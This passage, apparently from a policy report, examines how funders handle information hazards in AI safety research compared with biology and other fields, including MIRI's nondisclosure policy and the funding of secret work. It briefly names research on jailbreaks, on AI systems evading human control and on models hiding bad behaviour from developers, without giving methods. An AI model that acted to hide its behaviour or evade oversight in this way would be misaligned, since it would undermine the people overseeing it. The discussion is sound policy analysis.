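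The guidance does not cover AI-enabled biological design that could lead to something physical, such as an engineered organism. NTI says a separate framework for that is coming. For work done entirely on a computer, funders have to use their existing guidelines.

### Britain's approach to declaring risks

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, lists possible misuse risks in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated on 2 June 2026. They include the use of AI in research on pathogens or toxins, and unrestricted access to predictive software that could enable risky work. A computer-only project that the US policy would generally not cover could therefore need a risk assessment in Britain.

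UKRI's statement bans no category of research. UKRI will fund risky work if the applicants have suitable safeguards and responsible oversight, and it says that declaring a risk "will not prejudice funding decisions". It tries to get honest answers by reassuring applicants, whereas the US government threatens punishment. UKRI's promise can't be entirely true, because its reviewers must also consider whether a risky project is justified, and a funding panel may attach conditions. UKRI's approach may still work better for researchers who are unsure, since admitting a doubt doesn't put them at risk of an outright ban.

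The drawback of this approach is a very broad definition. UKRI's examples include models of how pathogens travel through the air, gene drives (genetic changes that spread quickly through a wild population) and the isolation of unknown microbes from wild animals. Much of this is ordinary, useful science. UKRI says it will avoid over-managing low-risk work, which is easier for a funder that asks for a declaration than for one that imposes a ban.

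The statement doesn't fully resolve the conflict that Lewis and colleagues pointed out between rules on open data and warnings about misuse. UKRI tells researchers to consider whether sharing could help someone do harm, and otherwise to follow its policies on open research. It can add special conditions to a grant, but it doesn't say who decides disputed cases.

### What AI safety funders publish

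Coefficient Giving supported NTI's work on the guidance, but it is not known to publish a comparable procedure for AI safety proposals, with named hazards, a screening step and a publication plan. Nor are the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, the Transformative AI Fund or Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of scientific research. These funders may well ask applicants about misuse or restrict publication in particular grants, but someone with a hazardous idea can't look up in advance how they would handle it.

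The public agencies' rules described above don't fill the gap. UKRI's statement applies to AI only where it overlaps with biology or medicine, and the US policy covers only the life sciences. Neither would cover a proposal to study how AI systems could evade human control, however dangerous the findings might be.

Applicants also have to worry that their proposals might leak. In 2023 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety among other causes, said the fund had no process to prevent leaks reliably. An applicant who knows this can leave the dangerous part out of the form and describe only what kind of result to expect and who might misuse it.

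Whether a funder can judge a proposal without seeing its sensitive details depends on the field. NTI's rapid screen needs only the name of the pathogen and the kind of change the team wants to make, so a funder could use it without seeing any sensitive method. If a field has no agreed categories of hazard, reviewers have to read the details to judge whether the work is hazardous, so even a fund that can't prevent leaks has to collect more sensitive information.

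### Why AI hazards are harder to list

The US policy names the agents it covers, many of which have killed people. Its seven outcomes are physical changes, and biologists already know how to measure most of them, such as whether a virus spreads more easily or resists a drug. They can also often tell from a plan which property an experiment might change, because causing that change is usually the purpose of the experiment.

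AI safety researchers often propose general methods whose most important use becomes clear only later. Someone reviewing RLHF in 2017 would have seen a way to teach AI systems what people want, and could not have foreseen ChatGPT. A reviewer of the work on induction heads could have foreseen its influence on H3 only by guessing that another group would use it to design a different kind of model.

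One could still try to write a list for AI. The rules below are invented, and each would send a proposal to a detailed review:

| Review any proposal that might... | Hazard it is meant to catch | Useful work it would also catch |
|---|---|---|
| improve an AI system's general reasoning | Powerful AI arriving sooner | Much of the work on making AI reliable |
| explain how a model works inside | Insights that lead to better designs, as with H3 | Nearly all interpretability research |
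| find ways past a model's safeguards | Jailbreaks that attackers can copy | Tests of safeguards before release |
| measure a dangerous ability | A guide to which model to misuse | Evaluations that governments rely on |

Together these rules would flag a large part of technical AI safety research. A rapid screen is worthwhile only if it lets reviewers ignore most proposals. In biology, even the crude keyword search by Sharma and colleagues flagged fewer than 5% of preprints. If the invented rules flagged half of the more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project, the funder would have to do over 400 detailed assessments. It could follow NTI and assess only the shortlist, but it would still check many projects whose hazard nobody could describe.

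Some hazards in AI research are easier to screen for than others. A proposal to build an autonomous hacking agent, or to measure whether AI helps novices with biological weapons, is as easy to recognise as the flu study because the danger comes from a known kind of misuse. Funders could already ask for a publication plan in these cases, using NTI's guidance as a model. Happe and Cito found that few papers on hacking agents reported concrete countermeasures, which suggests that such plans are needed. Capability spillover is harder to screen for because the method is harmless in itself.

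### What biology's lists have missed

Biology's lists are less complete than they look. For years the US government relied partly on lists of particular pathogens, and it describes its new policy as a shift to a "risk-based approach". In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomed the change, especially the individual review of borderline projects, and argued that no number of lists could cover everything biologists might come up with.

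Mirror bacteria, for example, were a late addition to the policy. No list of natural pathogens would have included an organism that nobody had ever made. The government added mirror organisms in a footnote about nineteen months after scientists published their warning in *Science*. That was fairly quick, but it depended on that warning. The next scheduled review could be as late as 2030.

The study of DNA-screening software shows another gap. It produced the kind of finding that calls for a publication plan. But the team did the design work on a computer, so the US policy would generally not have applied, and NTI's rapid screen would have referred the funder to its own guidelines.

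Biology's advantage over AI in screening proposals is one of degree. Its lists cover hazards that resemble past ones, which are most of what a funder sees, and experts can debate the rest using properties they know how to measure. AI funders have a much shorter record to learn from, and they disagree about more basic questions, such as whether making a model more reliable should count as a hazard.

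Some of the biology rules work without a complete list. Under the US policy, NTI's guidance and UKRI's statement, grantees have to report it if a project becomes more dangerous than expected. An AI funder could put the same duty in its grant agreements. For example, it could ask a team to contact it before publishing if a safety method also makes a model much better at general tests without making it larger.

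This would catch only hazards that the team recognises, so the Berkeley physicists of 1940 would have reported nothing. A team that does recognise a hazard must describe it to the funder, which creates a new risk if the funder can't prevent leaks.

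## Funding research that cannot be shown

Some groups deal with the risk of leaks by telling outsiders almost nothing, so funders have to decide whether to pay for research they can't read. Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer who compared AI safety organisations every year to help donors choose, wrote in 2018 that charlatans can take advantage of donors who fund anyone claiming their work is important and has to be secret. But if donors refuse to fund such work, Larks added, researchers have a reason to reveal hazardous findings in order to get paid.

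Larks pointed out that a group may publish nothing for reasons other than avoiding information hazards. It may have produced nothing worth publishing, its members may enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets, or they may be doing something wrong and want to hide it. To an outsider, such a group looks the same as one that is guarding a dangerous discovery. But a rule against funding secret work also does harm, some of which is hard to see because it consists of research that never starts. Researchers who expect to have to publish may avoid a promising subject because it could turn up something hazardous.

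### MIRI stops publishing by default

The best-known case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that had spent years on the mathematics of how a very capable AI should reason and make decisions. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its head, Nate Soares (2018), announced a policy he called "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

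Soares worried that MIRI's insights might also help people build more powerful AI, but several of his reasons for keeping the research private would have applied to harmless research too. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-finished ideas takes time. He compared the work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which few scientists needed to read once James Clerk Maxwell had condensed the ideas into a few equations. He also thought researchers concentrate better when they aren't wondering how their work will look to others.

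Another reason for MIRI's new policy did depend on the hazard. Its researchers had noticed that they were avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to think through, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Under the policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues and wait to consider its dangers until they wanted to release it more widely.

A funder should treat these reasons differently. If a finding is dangerous, there is a case for keeping it from almost everyone, perhaps including the funder. If the researchers don't want to spend months writing papers, they could still give the funder a short confidential report.

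Soares accepted that MIRI's nondisclosure policy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and attract donations, since donors would see less of the work. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it was less short of money and could better withstand them. A group that needed next year's grant to pay its staff would have had much less freedom to withhold its work, even if its findings were more dangerous.

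### The money MIRI raised afterwards

MIRI opened its annual fundraiser four days after announcing the policy. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well above its main target of $500,000 but short of the $1.2 million it wanted for faster growth (MIRI 2018). Several donation-matching schemes helped.

In 2018, MIRI raised just over $5.1 million, 12% less than the year before, and the number of new donors fell by 27%. These figures are little evidence of the policy's effect, because about $4.3 million had arrived before the fundraiser began and a cryptocurrency boom had made 2017 an unusually good year. By the end of 2021, after more large cryptocurrency donations, MIRI had about $30 million in cash and pledges, according to Larks. That was roughly five years' spending, so MIRI didn't hold a fundraiser.

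MIRI raised money despite its secrecy, but it had existed since 2000 and its supporters already knew its people and ideas. A new group that kept its research secret would have had nothing to show funders.

### How Open Philanthropy decided

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had found MIRI difficult to judge even when MIRI published its research. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research, whose technical quality it struggled to assess. The following year, it increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher who cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the wider field. Open Philanthropy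 had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

Even then, Open Philanthropy was sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions. It gave the money because it thought MIRI's unusual approach had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is a reasonable way to fund a long shot, but the decision relied on a paper that an outside expert could read and assess.

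After MIRI adopted its policy, Open Philanthropy changed how it set the size of its grants. A committee of staff and outside advisers who knew the organisations voted on an amount, and Open Philanthropy took the average. MIRI (2019) announced a two-year grant of $2,112,500 set this way, alongside $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) puts its grant at $2,652,500, apparently because Open Philanthropy added money that November. Open Philanthropy later granted a further $7,703,750, explaining that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgement had set the amount. The short explanation doesn't mention anyone reading the unpublished research.

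Averaging votes reduces the risk of the unilateralist's curse, in which one person's overestimate decides the grant. But if none of the voters has seen the secret work, their average is still a guess based on what they knew before.

### What outsiders could learn about the results

The policy also spoiled a useful test of MIRI's progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led its mathematical research, publicly predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each of five areas in 2018. When he scored the published work against his predictions, it fell short in three areas and matched them in two. But more of the research had stayed private than he expected, so MIRI warned that the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell how much it would disclose.

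MIRI described the private work only in general terms. It called its progress on the new research in 2018 "steady and significant", but also significantly slower than it would have liked. In December 2020 it announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had been a disappointment and was being wound down. Most of its engineers left. MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020, by Larks's figures, although this also paid for public research, workshops and offices.

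Larks had given little weight to MIRI's own reports of progress, because organisations differ in how optimistically they describe themselves. In 2019 Larks worried that MIRI was becoming isolated. Two academic philosophers had criticised its theory of decision-making. Larks thought their criticisms were mostly mistaken, but they had shown that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were arguing against. Secrecy had probably made MIRI's isolation worse. After the programme failed, Larks wrote in 2021 that the news changed little, because Larks had never given MIRI much credit for research that outsiders could not see.

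Because MIRI kept the research private, outside experts had no chance to spot a problem earlier, and another group could spend years on the same ideas as long as the details stay private. The failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, since ambitious research often fails in public too. Admitting the failure is some evidence of MIRI's honesty, because a dishonest group could have gone on claiming progress.

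### How much information a funder loses

An example with invented numbers shows how much a funder learns from publications. Suppose 30% of research groups are strong. A strong group publishes a good paper during the grant 80% of the time, and a weak group does so 10% of the time. When a group publishes a good paper, the chance that it is strong is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%.

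The table applies the same assumptions to 100 groups that are free to publish, and to 100 that keep everything secret:

| What the funder sees | Strong groups | Weak groups | Chance that a group is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open group publishes a good paper | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| An open group publishes nothing | 6 | 63 | 9% |
| A secret group publishes nothing | 30 | 70 | 30% |

An open group that publishes nothing is less likely to be strong, because a strong group would probably have published something. A secret group publishes nothing whether or not it is strong, so the funder's estimate of the chance that it is strong stays at 30%. A funder that can afford to renew 31 grants can choose the 31 open groups that published, 24 of which are strong, but if it has to choose 31 secret groups at random, about nine will be strong.

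The 30% figure holds only if strong and weak groups are equally likely to choose secrecy. If half of the weak groups choose it but only a fifth of the strong ones do, the chance that a group that chooses secrecy is strong falls to 15%. This could happen if weak groups use secrecy to hide their lack of results. If the proportions are reversed, perhaps because strong groups are more likely to find something dangerous, the chance rises to 52%. A funder rarely has the evidence to tell which is true, and one that assumes the worst will drive away strong groups that have a good reason for secrecy.

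The lost information matters less if a funder would fund the work anyway. A 30% chance of excellent research may easily be worth one grant. The information matters more when the grant comes up for renewal, because the funder has no better idea than before of whether to stop funding the work.

### Grants that donors can't see

Small donors can face a similar problem when they give through a fund, because they don't know exactly what it is paying for, even though its managers may. In 2021 EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund among others, made public reports on its grants optional, after several people said they weren't applying because they didn't want one. A manager said that good reasons for privacy included a worry about future jobs or a request for money for mental health support. The manager added that asking for privacy would very rarely hurt the chances of an individual or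 a new organisation, though it might slightly hurt those of an established organisation.

A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund later wrote that only a small minority of the anonymous applications and grants were private because of information hazards. Most people who asked for privacy were trying to avoid public association with the fund's community, which includes the effective altruism movement. In one set of payouts, 52 anonymous grants totalled about $1.4 million, an average of $27,000 each. Hazardous research therefore seems to account for few of the grants that donors can't see, although a single organisation such as MIRI can receive far more than those 52 grants combined.

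Some donors objected strongly. One called the fund a "black box" and said that, for all anyone knew, the managers could be giving money to charities run by their friends. The objections grew stronger after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. Another donor noted that the head of EA Funds had said the funds were mostly for donors happy to rely on the managers' judgement, but Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, recommended funds like these to "most people".

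EA Funds replied that the vast majority of grants were public and that its trustees oversaw large ones. It also passed some private applications to private donors, so that donations from the public wouldn't fund projects the public couldn't see. One manager said that people who weren't comfortable trusting the managers probably shouldn't donate to the fund. Donors normally decide whom to trust by looking at past decisions, but they can see only some of the fund's decisions.

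Donors suggested two compromises. The first was to let them restrict their donations to public grants. This would have almost no effect unless most donors did it, because the fund could pay for the anonymous grants with everyone else's money. A Long-Term Future Fund manager gave an example in which 10% of the fund's grants are anonymous. If donors restricted 80% of donations to public grants, the anonymous grants would take up half of the remaining 20%, and the donors who hadn't restricted their money might well object.

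The second was to publish the total spent on each purpose without naming anyone. A fund could report how much it had spent on research it considered too hazardous to describe. Donors would still have to trust the managers about the quality of the work, but they would know how much money depended on that trust. If the fund made only one such grant in a year, even the total might reveal too much, so the fund might have to report several years' spending as one figure.

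### Letting somebody read the work

Larks suggested that major donors could read the secret research and tell everyone else whether it was worth supporting. A large funder can afford expert staff, and the research group has a strong reason to cooperate. But small donors may read too much into the funder's approval. Open Philanthropy kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small partly because it feared that a larger one would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. It then gave $3.75 million while still sceptical. A donor who copied that decision could easily have mistaken a speculative grant for a firm recommendation.

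A funder who lacks the expertise to judge the work could instead send it to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. In the invented example, a reviewer who approves 80% of strong groups and 10% of weak ones is as informative as a published paper, and approval raises the funder's estimate that the group is strong from 30% to 77%. If the reviewer is a friend of the group and approves 40% of weak groups, the estimate rises only to 46%. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding a suitable reviewer even for published work. For secret work, the group also has to trust the reviewer, which favours people who already share its assumptions.

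A funder also can't safely keep asking reviewers until one is enthusiastic, because the unilateralist's curse applies to reviewers too. If ten independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of approving a weak group, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. So the funder should give unfavourable reviews their proper weight, as Open Philanthropy seems to have done in 2017.

Governments have a more developed version of this arrangement for classified research. The officials who choose projects and the scientists who advise them hold security clearances that let them read the work. The government checks their backgrounds, limits what each person can see, and can prosecute them for leaks. It can also consult cleared scientists from outside the funding agency. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government on classified subjects since 1960.

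Letting people with security clearance read secret research doesn't guarantee good decisions about it, though. From the 1970s the US government spent around $20 million over about two decades on secret research into "remote viewing", a supposed psychic ability to see distant places. Plenty of people had permission to read the results, but few of them had a reason to ask whether the whole idea was worthless. In 1995 the CIA asked an outside research organisation to evaluate the work. The evaluation found that remote viewing had never guided an intelligence operation, and the programme then ended.

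A foundation could copy the useful parts by limiting who sees what and by choosing some reviewers from outside the group's circle. It can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and if someone breaks a confidentiality agreement, it can usually only sue after the secret is out.

### Judging by the past, or waiting

A funder that can't read a group's current work can look at its earlier work instead. This takes little effort and adds no risk of a leak, but it is unfair to new groups. Larks thought new organisations should get more of their money from people who know them well, which helps only if those people have money to give.

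An organisation's good record may also be in a different subject from the research it wants funded. MIRI made its name in mathematics, but its private programme involved building software and needed a much wider range of engineers. Its work on logical induction was therefore limited evidence about whether the new programme would succeed. MIRI did go on publishing some mathematics, including "Embedded Agency", on how to think about a decision-maker that is part of the world it reasons about. This gave funders a recent sample of MIRI's thinking, but from the part of its research they were already best able to judge.

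The group can also promise to publish later, on a fixed date or once a defence exists. A group that knows people will eventually check its work has less reason to bluff. However, the evidence may come too late to be useful. If a funder renews a grant every year and the results appear after three years, it has to make two renewals without them. If the hazard still exists on the promised date, the group will have to break its promise or do harm. Soares noted that delay also gives other researchers less time to build on a finding.

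### A committee and a public log

The most detailed proposal comes from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July 2026. The review committee described earlier would have to record five things before a team could withhold anything:

- who might misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether the team could reduce the danger, for example by removing details or using managed access
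- how much the team will release, and to whom
- when the committee will reconsider

If any of these is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse. A public log would list the kinds of material the team had withheld, the committee members who had signed the decision, and when they would review it again. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case would then review it.

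This proposal almost reverses MIRI's policy. MIRI kept a result private unless someone decided to release it, whereas a team following this proposal would need a specific reason for each restriction, and a general wish to avoid distraction wouldn't be enough. But researchers would again have to spend time assessing their findings, which was part of what MIRI wanted to avoid.

The main weakness for a funder is that the committee judges whether secrecy is justified rather than the quality of the work, and a worthless project can still come with an alarming account of possible misuse. The lead researcher also sits on the committee, which may have only three members. The log could draw attention to a subject, much as American physicists' silence on uranium did during the Second World War. A funder could fix the first problem by asking the two outside members for a confidential opinion on the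 quality of the work, since they will have read at least some of it.

Such an opinion would be more than most published papers in the field get. In a small pilot study for the same proposal, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim. Only one person assessed the papers, and with so small a sample the true share could be as high as 28%. Still, the calculation above probably exaggerates what funders lose through secrecy. It assumes that they can recognise a good paper when they see one, but outsiders seldom seem to check even the field's open research.

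## The case that AI safety is harder to fund, premise by premise

The claim that information hazards make AI safety harder to fund than other fields is about choosing well among proposals, not about raising money. It has six premises:

1. AI safety research produces hazardous results more often than research in other fields.
2. The harm those results could do is at least as great.
3. Reviewers find the hazards harder to recognise in a proposal.
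4. Funders have weaker ways to screen proposals and to review them in confidence.
5. A funder's decision changes what people end up knowing.
6. These facts, and not others, make the grants hard to choose.

A funder can mostly ignore the first four premises if the fifth is false, because refusing a grant wouldn't keep hazardous information from anyone. If the sixth is false, AI safety may still be hard to fund, but for reasons that better handling of hazards wouldn't address.

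### How often hazards arise

AI safety work ranges from introductory courses to jailbreaks, so a single rate of hazard for the whole field would mean little. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes nine kinds of grant that it counts as successes. Five paid for public data on AI progress, maps of AI activity around the world, scholarships, a mentoring programme for new researchers, and online courses. Results from these five seem unlikely to help anyone do harm. The other four include tests of models' biological and hacking abilities, which carry an attention hazard. The nine were chosen as successes and are not a representative sample, but a safety funder clearly supports a lot of low-hazard work. Most research on laws and institutions also carries little hazard, as does most forecasting, though an estimate of one specific misuse risk can be an exception.

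Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* on technical AI safety offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. Judging by the summaries, only the work on jailbreaks would normally produce something an attacker could copy. Four other areas, including research on systems that do more of their reasoning in plain language, might help people design better models. Another five deal with how models could hide bad behaviour or how developers could catch it, and later models might learn from the published details. By this loose standard, ten of the 21 areas carry some hazard. One or two would remain if we counted only results that could help someone do serious harm soon after publication.

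Biosecurity is a fairer comparison for technical AI safety than biology as a whole. The crude search of preprints flagged about 1% in biology, which makes technical AI safety look much worse, but AI safety was created to study a danger and most of biology has nothing to do with pathogens. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity, which closed in May 2026, sought cheap air filters and better masks, but also tests of whether AI can help experts work on dangerous new pathogens. Technical AI safety has much the same mixture of harmless and sensitive work. Computer security researchers produce hazards more often than either group, since every flaw they find is a hazard until somebody fixes it.

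The first premise is therefore true only in a narrow form. Technical AI safety research probably creates a small risk of advancing AI capabilities more often than most sciences create any hazard. There is no good evidence that it produces results that would directly help an attacker more often than biosecurity research does, and it probably produces them less often than computer security research.

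### How much harm is at stake

Many people who fund AI safety believe that powerful AI could kill everyone. If they are right, very few dangers in other fields are as large, though mirror bacteria might be. Some of the harm from AI would also be biological, which complicates the comparison with biology. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. That is a forecast, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI, but it is a reason not to treat the two fields' dangers as separate.

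A result connected with a huge catastrophe isn't necessarily very harmful itself. A virus's genetic sequence could be the last thing an attacker lacks, whereas a typical safety result might bring powerful AI forward by a few days at most. But even a very small increase in the risk of extinction would matter. The biology paper in the earlier example did expected harm equivalent to 10,000 deaths a year. A safety result would do as much expected harm as one year of that if it raised the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by about one in 800,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so nobody can show that the safety result is less harmful than the biology paper.

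The same arithmetic applies to the benefits. A result that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 800,000 saves 10,000 expected lives. High stakes make it worse to approve a harmful project and worse to reject a good one, but they don't help the funder tell the two apart. The second premise therefore does more to explain why the choice matters than why it is hard. A funder who accepts the danger from AI should still accept the premise. The stakes are about as high in biology and much lower in cryptography.

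### Recognising a hazard in a proposal

The third premise has the best evidence behind it, at least for capability spillover, as the RLHF and H3 cases show. Evaluation research also has a hazard that is easy to miss. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, seeks very difficult tests of dangerous abilities, including the ability to automate AI research. A developer could train its models to do better on such a test, and a reviewer who thought of the test only as a measurement would miss this. Coefficient Giving is aware of the problem and also offers to fund guidance on how to avoid "turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets".

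The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, warns applicants that many capabilities are dual-use. An AI that bargains well, for example, might reach fair agreements or cheat the other side. The foundation says it would especially value definitions and measures that separate desirable from undesirable uses. A funder would need such distinctions to write a checklist like NTI's, but researchers still have to develop them.

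Misuse is easier to recognise because some proposals have to describe their own hazards. Coefficient Giving, for example, says it will consider tests of abilities it doesn't list if applicants supply a threat model, which explains how the ability could lead to a catastrophe.

Biologists and physicists have also missed hazards, as the mousepox and Berkeley cases show, though the mousepox hazard could be seen in the research plan. So the third premise holds for spillover but mostly fails for misuse.

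### Screening and confidential review

At least one AI safety funder does have written rules on hazardous findings. This is the AI Safety Fund, a pool of just over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists. Its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity told applicants to explain how they would secure sensitive data and results, and to have a clear procedure for security-sensitive findings, including unexpected ones. The fund preferred open release, but applicants could argue for limited access if openness might do harm. Its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity applied the same criteria.

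This is close to the publication plan that NTI recommends, so it is a modest counterexample to the fourth premise. However, the criteria don't mention capability spillover, and applicants have to spot the hazards themselves. The fund also said it might show strong applications to other philanthropists if the applicants agreed, which helps good projects find money but gives any hazardous details more readers. It planned eight to ten grants of up to $600,000 each, for a total of at most $6 million, which is less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026.

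In its call on capability evaluations, Coefficient Giving treats the responsible disclosure of dangerous results as a research topic but sets no disclosure rule for applicants. At least one other call for AI safety proposals has excluded work that makes systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance. That rule would exclude some safety work that also advances capabilities, but it might still allow an interpretability project whose findings helped somebody design a better model.

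Comparing fields within one funder is more useful than comparing whole fields. Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026, and its public call for that work has no criterion for information hazards either. Applicants to that call and to the 2025 call on technical AI safety first submitted a short summary, of 500 words for biosecurity and 300 for AI. These summaries leave little room for dangerous detail, though the funder may not have intended the length as a precaution, and staff may ask about hazards later.

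The difference in screening is therefore between government agencies and private foundations. Biology seems better screened mainly because governments pay for much of it and have written rules for the research they fund. Outside the AI companies, AI safety depends heavily on foundations. The fourth premise is true of the field today, but funders could largely fix the screening problem for misuse by adopting existing rules.

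### What a refusal prevents

Refusing to fund a project keeps its result from becoming known only if nobody else would pay for the work. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate that Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety through 2024. A refusal from Coefficient Giving could therefore easily end a small group's project. The guide describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and got money from Coefficient Giving to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and a Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought a slower decision would probably have lost them.

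But the researchers would presumably have gone on doing research somewhere. If another AI company had hired them, it might have kept their findings secret, which would have made misuse less likely. That company would also have applied any spillover directly to its own models. In a case like this, refusing funding mainly changes who knows the result.

A grant matters most for work that companies would neglect. For example, Coefficient Giving notes that developers have an incentive to play down their models' risks, which is a good reason to pay outsiders to test those models. Capability spillover best supports the first and third premises, but companies would often do the research with the most spillover anyway, which is a problem for the argument as a whole. The exceptions are a general insight that no company has had yet and a tool for misuse that a small team publishes.

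Private money may also make each refusal less important. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving who posts as lukeprog, wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Applicants refused by one funder will have more others to try, which will make the unilateralist's curse worse. The fifth premise is true for some grants and false for many others. Biology is similar, since private funders continued to support embryo research when the US government would not.

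### The five fields compared

| Premise | AI safety | Biology | Nuclear physics | Cryptography | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazardous results are common | Partly: often mild spillover in technical work, little in governance | No: about 1% of preprints by a crude count | Only in fission research around 1940 | No: the NSA found problems in 2 of about 46 papers | Yes: finding flaws is the purpose |
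| 2. The possible harm is very great | Yes, if powerful AI could cause extinction | Yes: a pandemic, or worse from mirror bacteria | Yes: atomic bombs | Less: mainly lost intelligence | Usually less: theft and disruption |
| 3. Hazards are hard to recognise | Yes for spillover, mostly no for misuse | Sometimes: reviewers missed mousepox | Sometimes: the Berkeley team missed one | Less so for NSA experts | No: the flaw is the finding |
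| 4. Screening is weak | Mostly: few funders publish rules | Not for US public money, but often for private money | Yes, until journals agreed to hold papers in 1940 | No: the NSF could ask the NSA | Before funding, yes, but disclosure rules help later |
| 5. A funder's decision changes what becomes known | Sometimes: companies do much of the same work | Often, unless private money replaces a grant | Not for small experiments, but yes for reactors | Rarely: the work needs few materials | Rarely: many people look for flaws without grants |

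AI safety differs most clearly from the other fields on the third premise. But hazards make a particular grant hard to choose only if several premises are true of the same proposal. 80,000 Hours says that one call for proposals might give a grantmaker 500 projects. Suppose 30% of them could produce something hazardous, a third of those hazards are hard to see in the proposal, and a refusal would make a real difference in half of the remaining cases. That leaves 25 projects, or 5%.

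These numbers are invented, and the 25 could include some of the most important projects. The overlap might also be smaller, because the projects with the most spillover are often the ones where a refusal matters least. Either way, the grantmaker also has to rank the other 475, and information hazards can't explain why that is difficult.

### Too few people to choose the grants

Muehlhauser says good projects go unfunded because Coefficient Giving doesn't have enough staff to choose grants. It expects to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from its main donor, Good Ventures. He estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At $30 million to $100 million each, it would take 10 to 33 people to spend $1 billion. When Coefficient Giving hires one person fewer, he says, the money that person would have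 directed usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving extended its job application deadline in May because too few people had applied.

Not all commenters on the post were convinced. Scott Alexander, a writer who has sometimes chosen grants for another funder, named five organisations that he thought could make good use of another $10 million. He couldn't see why a shortage of staff should stop Coefficient Giving from funding them. Muehlhauser gave reasons that didn't involve information hazards: some groups don't want to depend on one funder, some could use the money well but not as well as the alternatives, and some were still waiting for his staff to review them.

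Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, put the field at about 1,400 workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and thought that should be plenty of grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the more relevant group was people who could work in the field if someone funded them. A third commenter said the ratio looked low compared with fields such as space technology, where applications can run to 75 pages, and wondered how much the funders used part-time outside reviewers.

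This suggests that the shortage depends partly on how Coefficient Giving works. Its staff increasingly design new organisations and look for people to run them, which takes far longer than reading applications. Concern about harmful grants could also slow their work. One commenter cited the grant to OpenAI as a reason for care, but that worry is about helping a company grow, not about publishing a finding.

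### No agreed measure and little feedback

Coefficient Giving looks for global health grants that do at least 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, but it doesn't apply this test to AI safety. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety grantmakers usually combine personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a fund manager guessed that the managers made explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for only 5% to 20% of grants.

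Feedback is also slow. A malaria charity can count cases after a year or two, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a research grant prevented, and if a catastrophe happened, it would be too late to learn from it. Grantmakers therefore use indirect signs of success, such as whether graduates of a training programme get jobs in AI safety. Coefficient Giving has admitted that it was slow to recognise how advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and said it was trying to catch up in 2025.

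Hazards are also harder to deal with because funders have no agreed measure of how much safety a project would add. With one, they could subtract the harm from capability spillover, as in Christiano's formula. At present they can't reliably compare two harmless projects, so an exact estimate of spillover would still leave them unsure which projects to fund.

Some applicants blame funders' informal review methods. The head of an advocacy group that several safety funders had turned down complained in 2025 that the funders gave him no scores and no clear standard to meet. He was not a neutral judge, and a scoring sheet can't supply knowledge that nobody has. But it could at least require reviewers to record how much weight they give to a possible hazard, which would help with both problems.

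### Money from the companies that build AI

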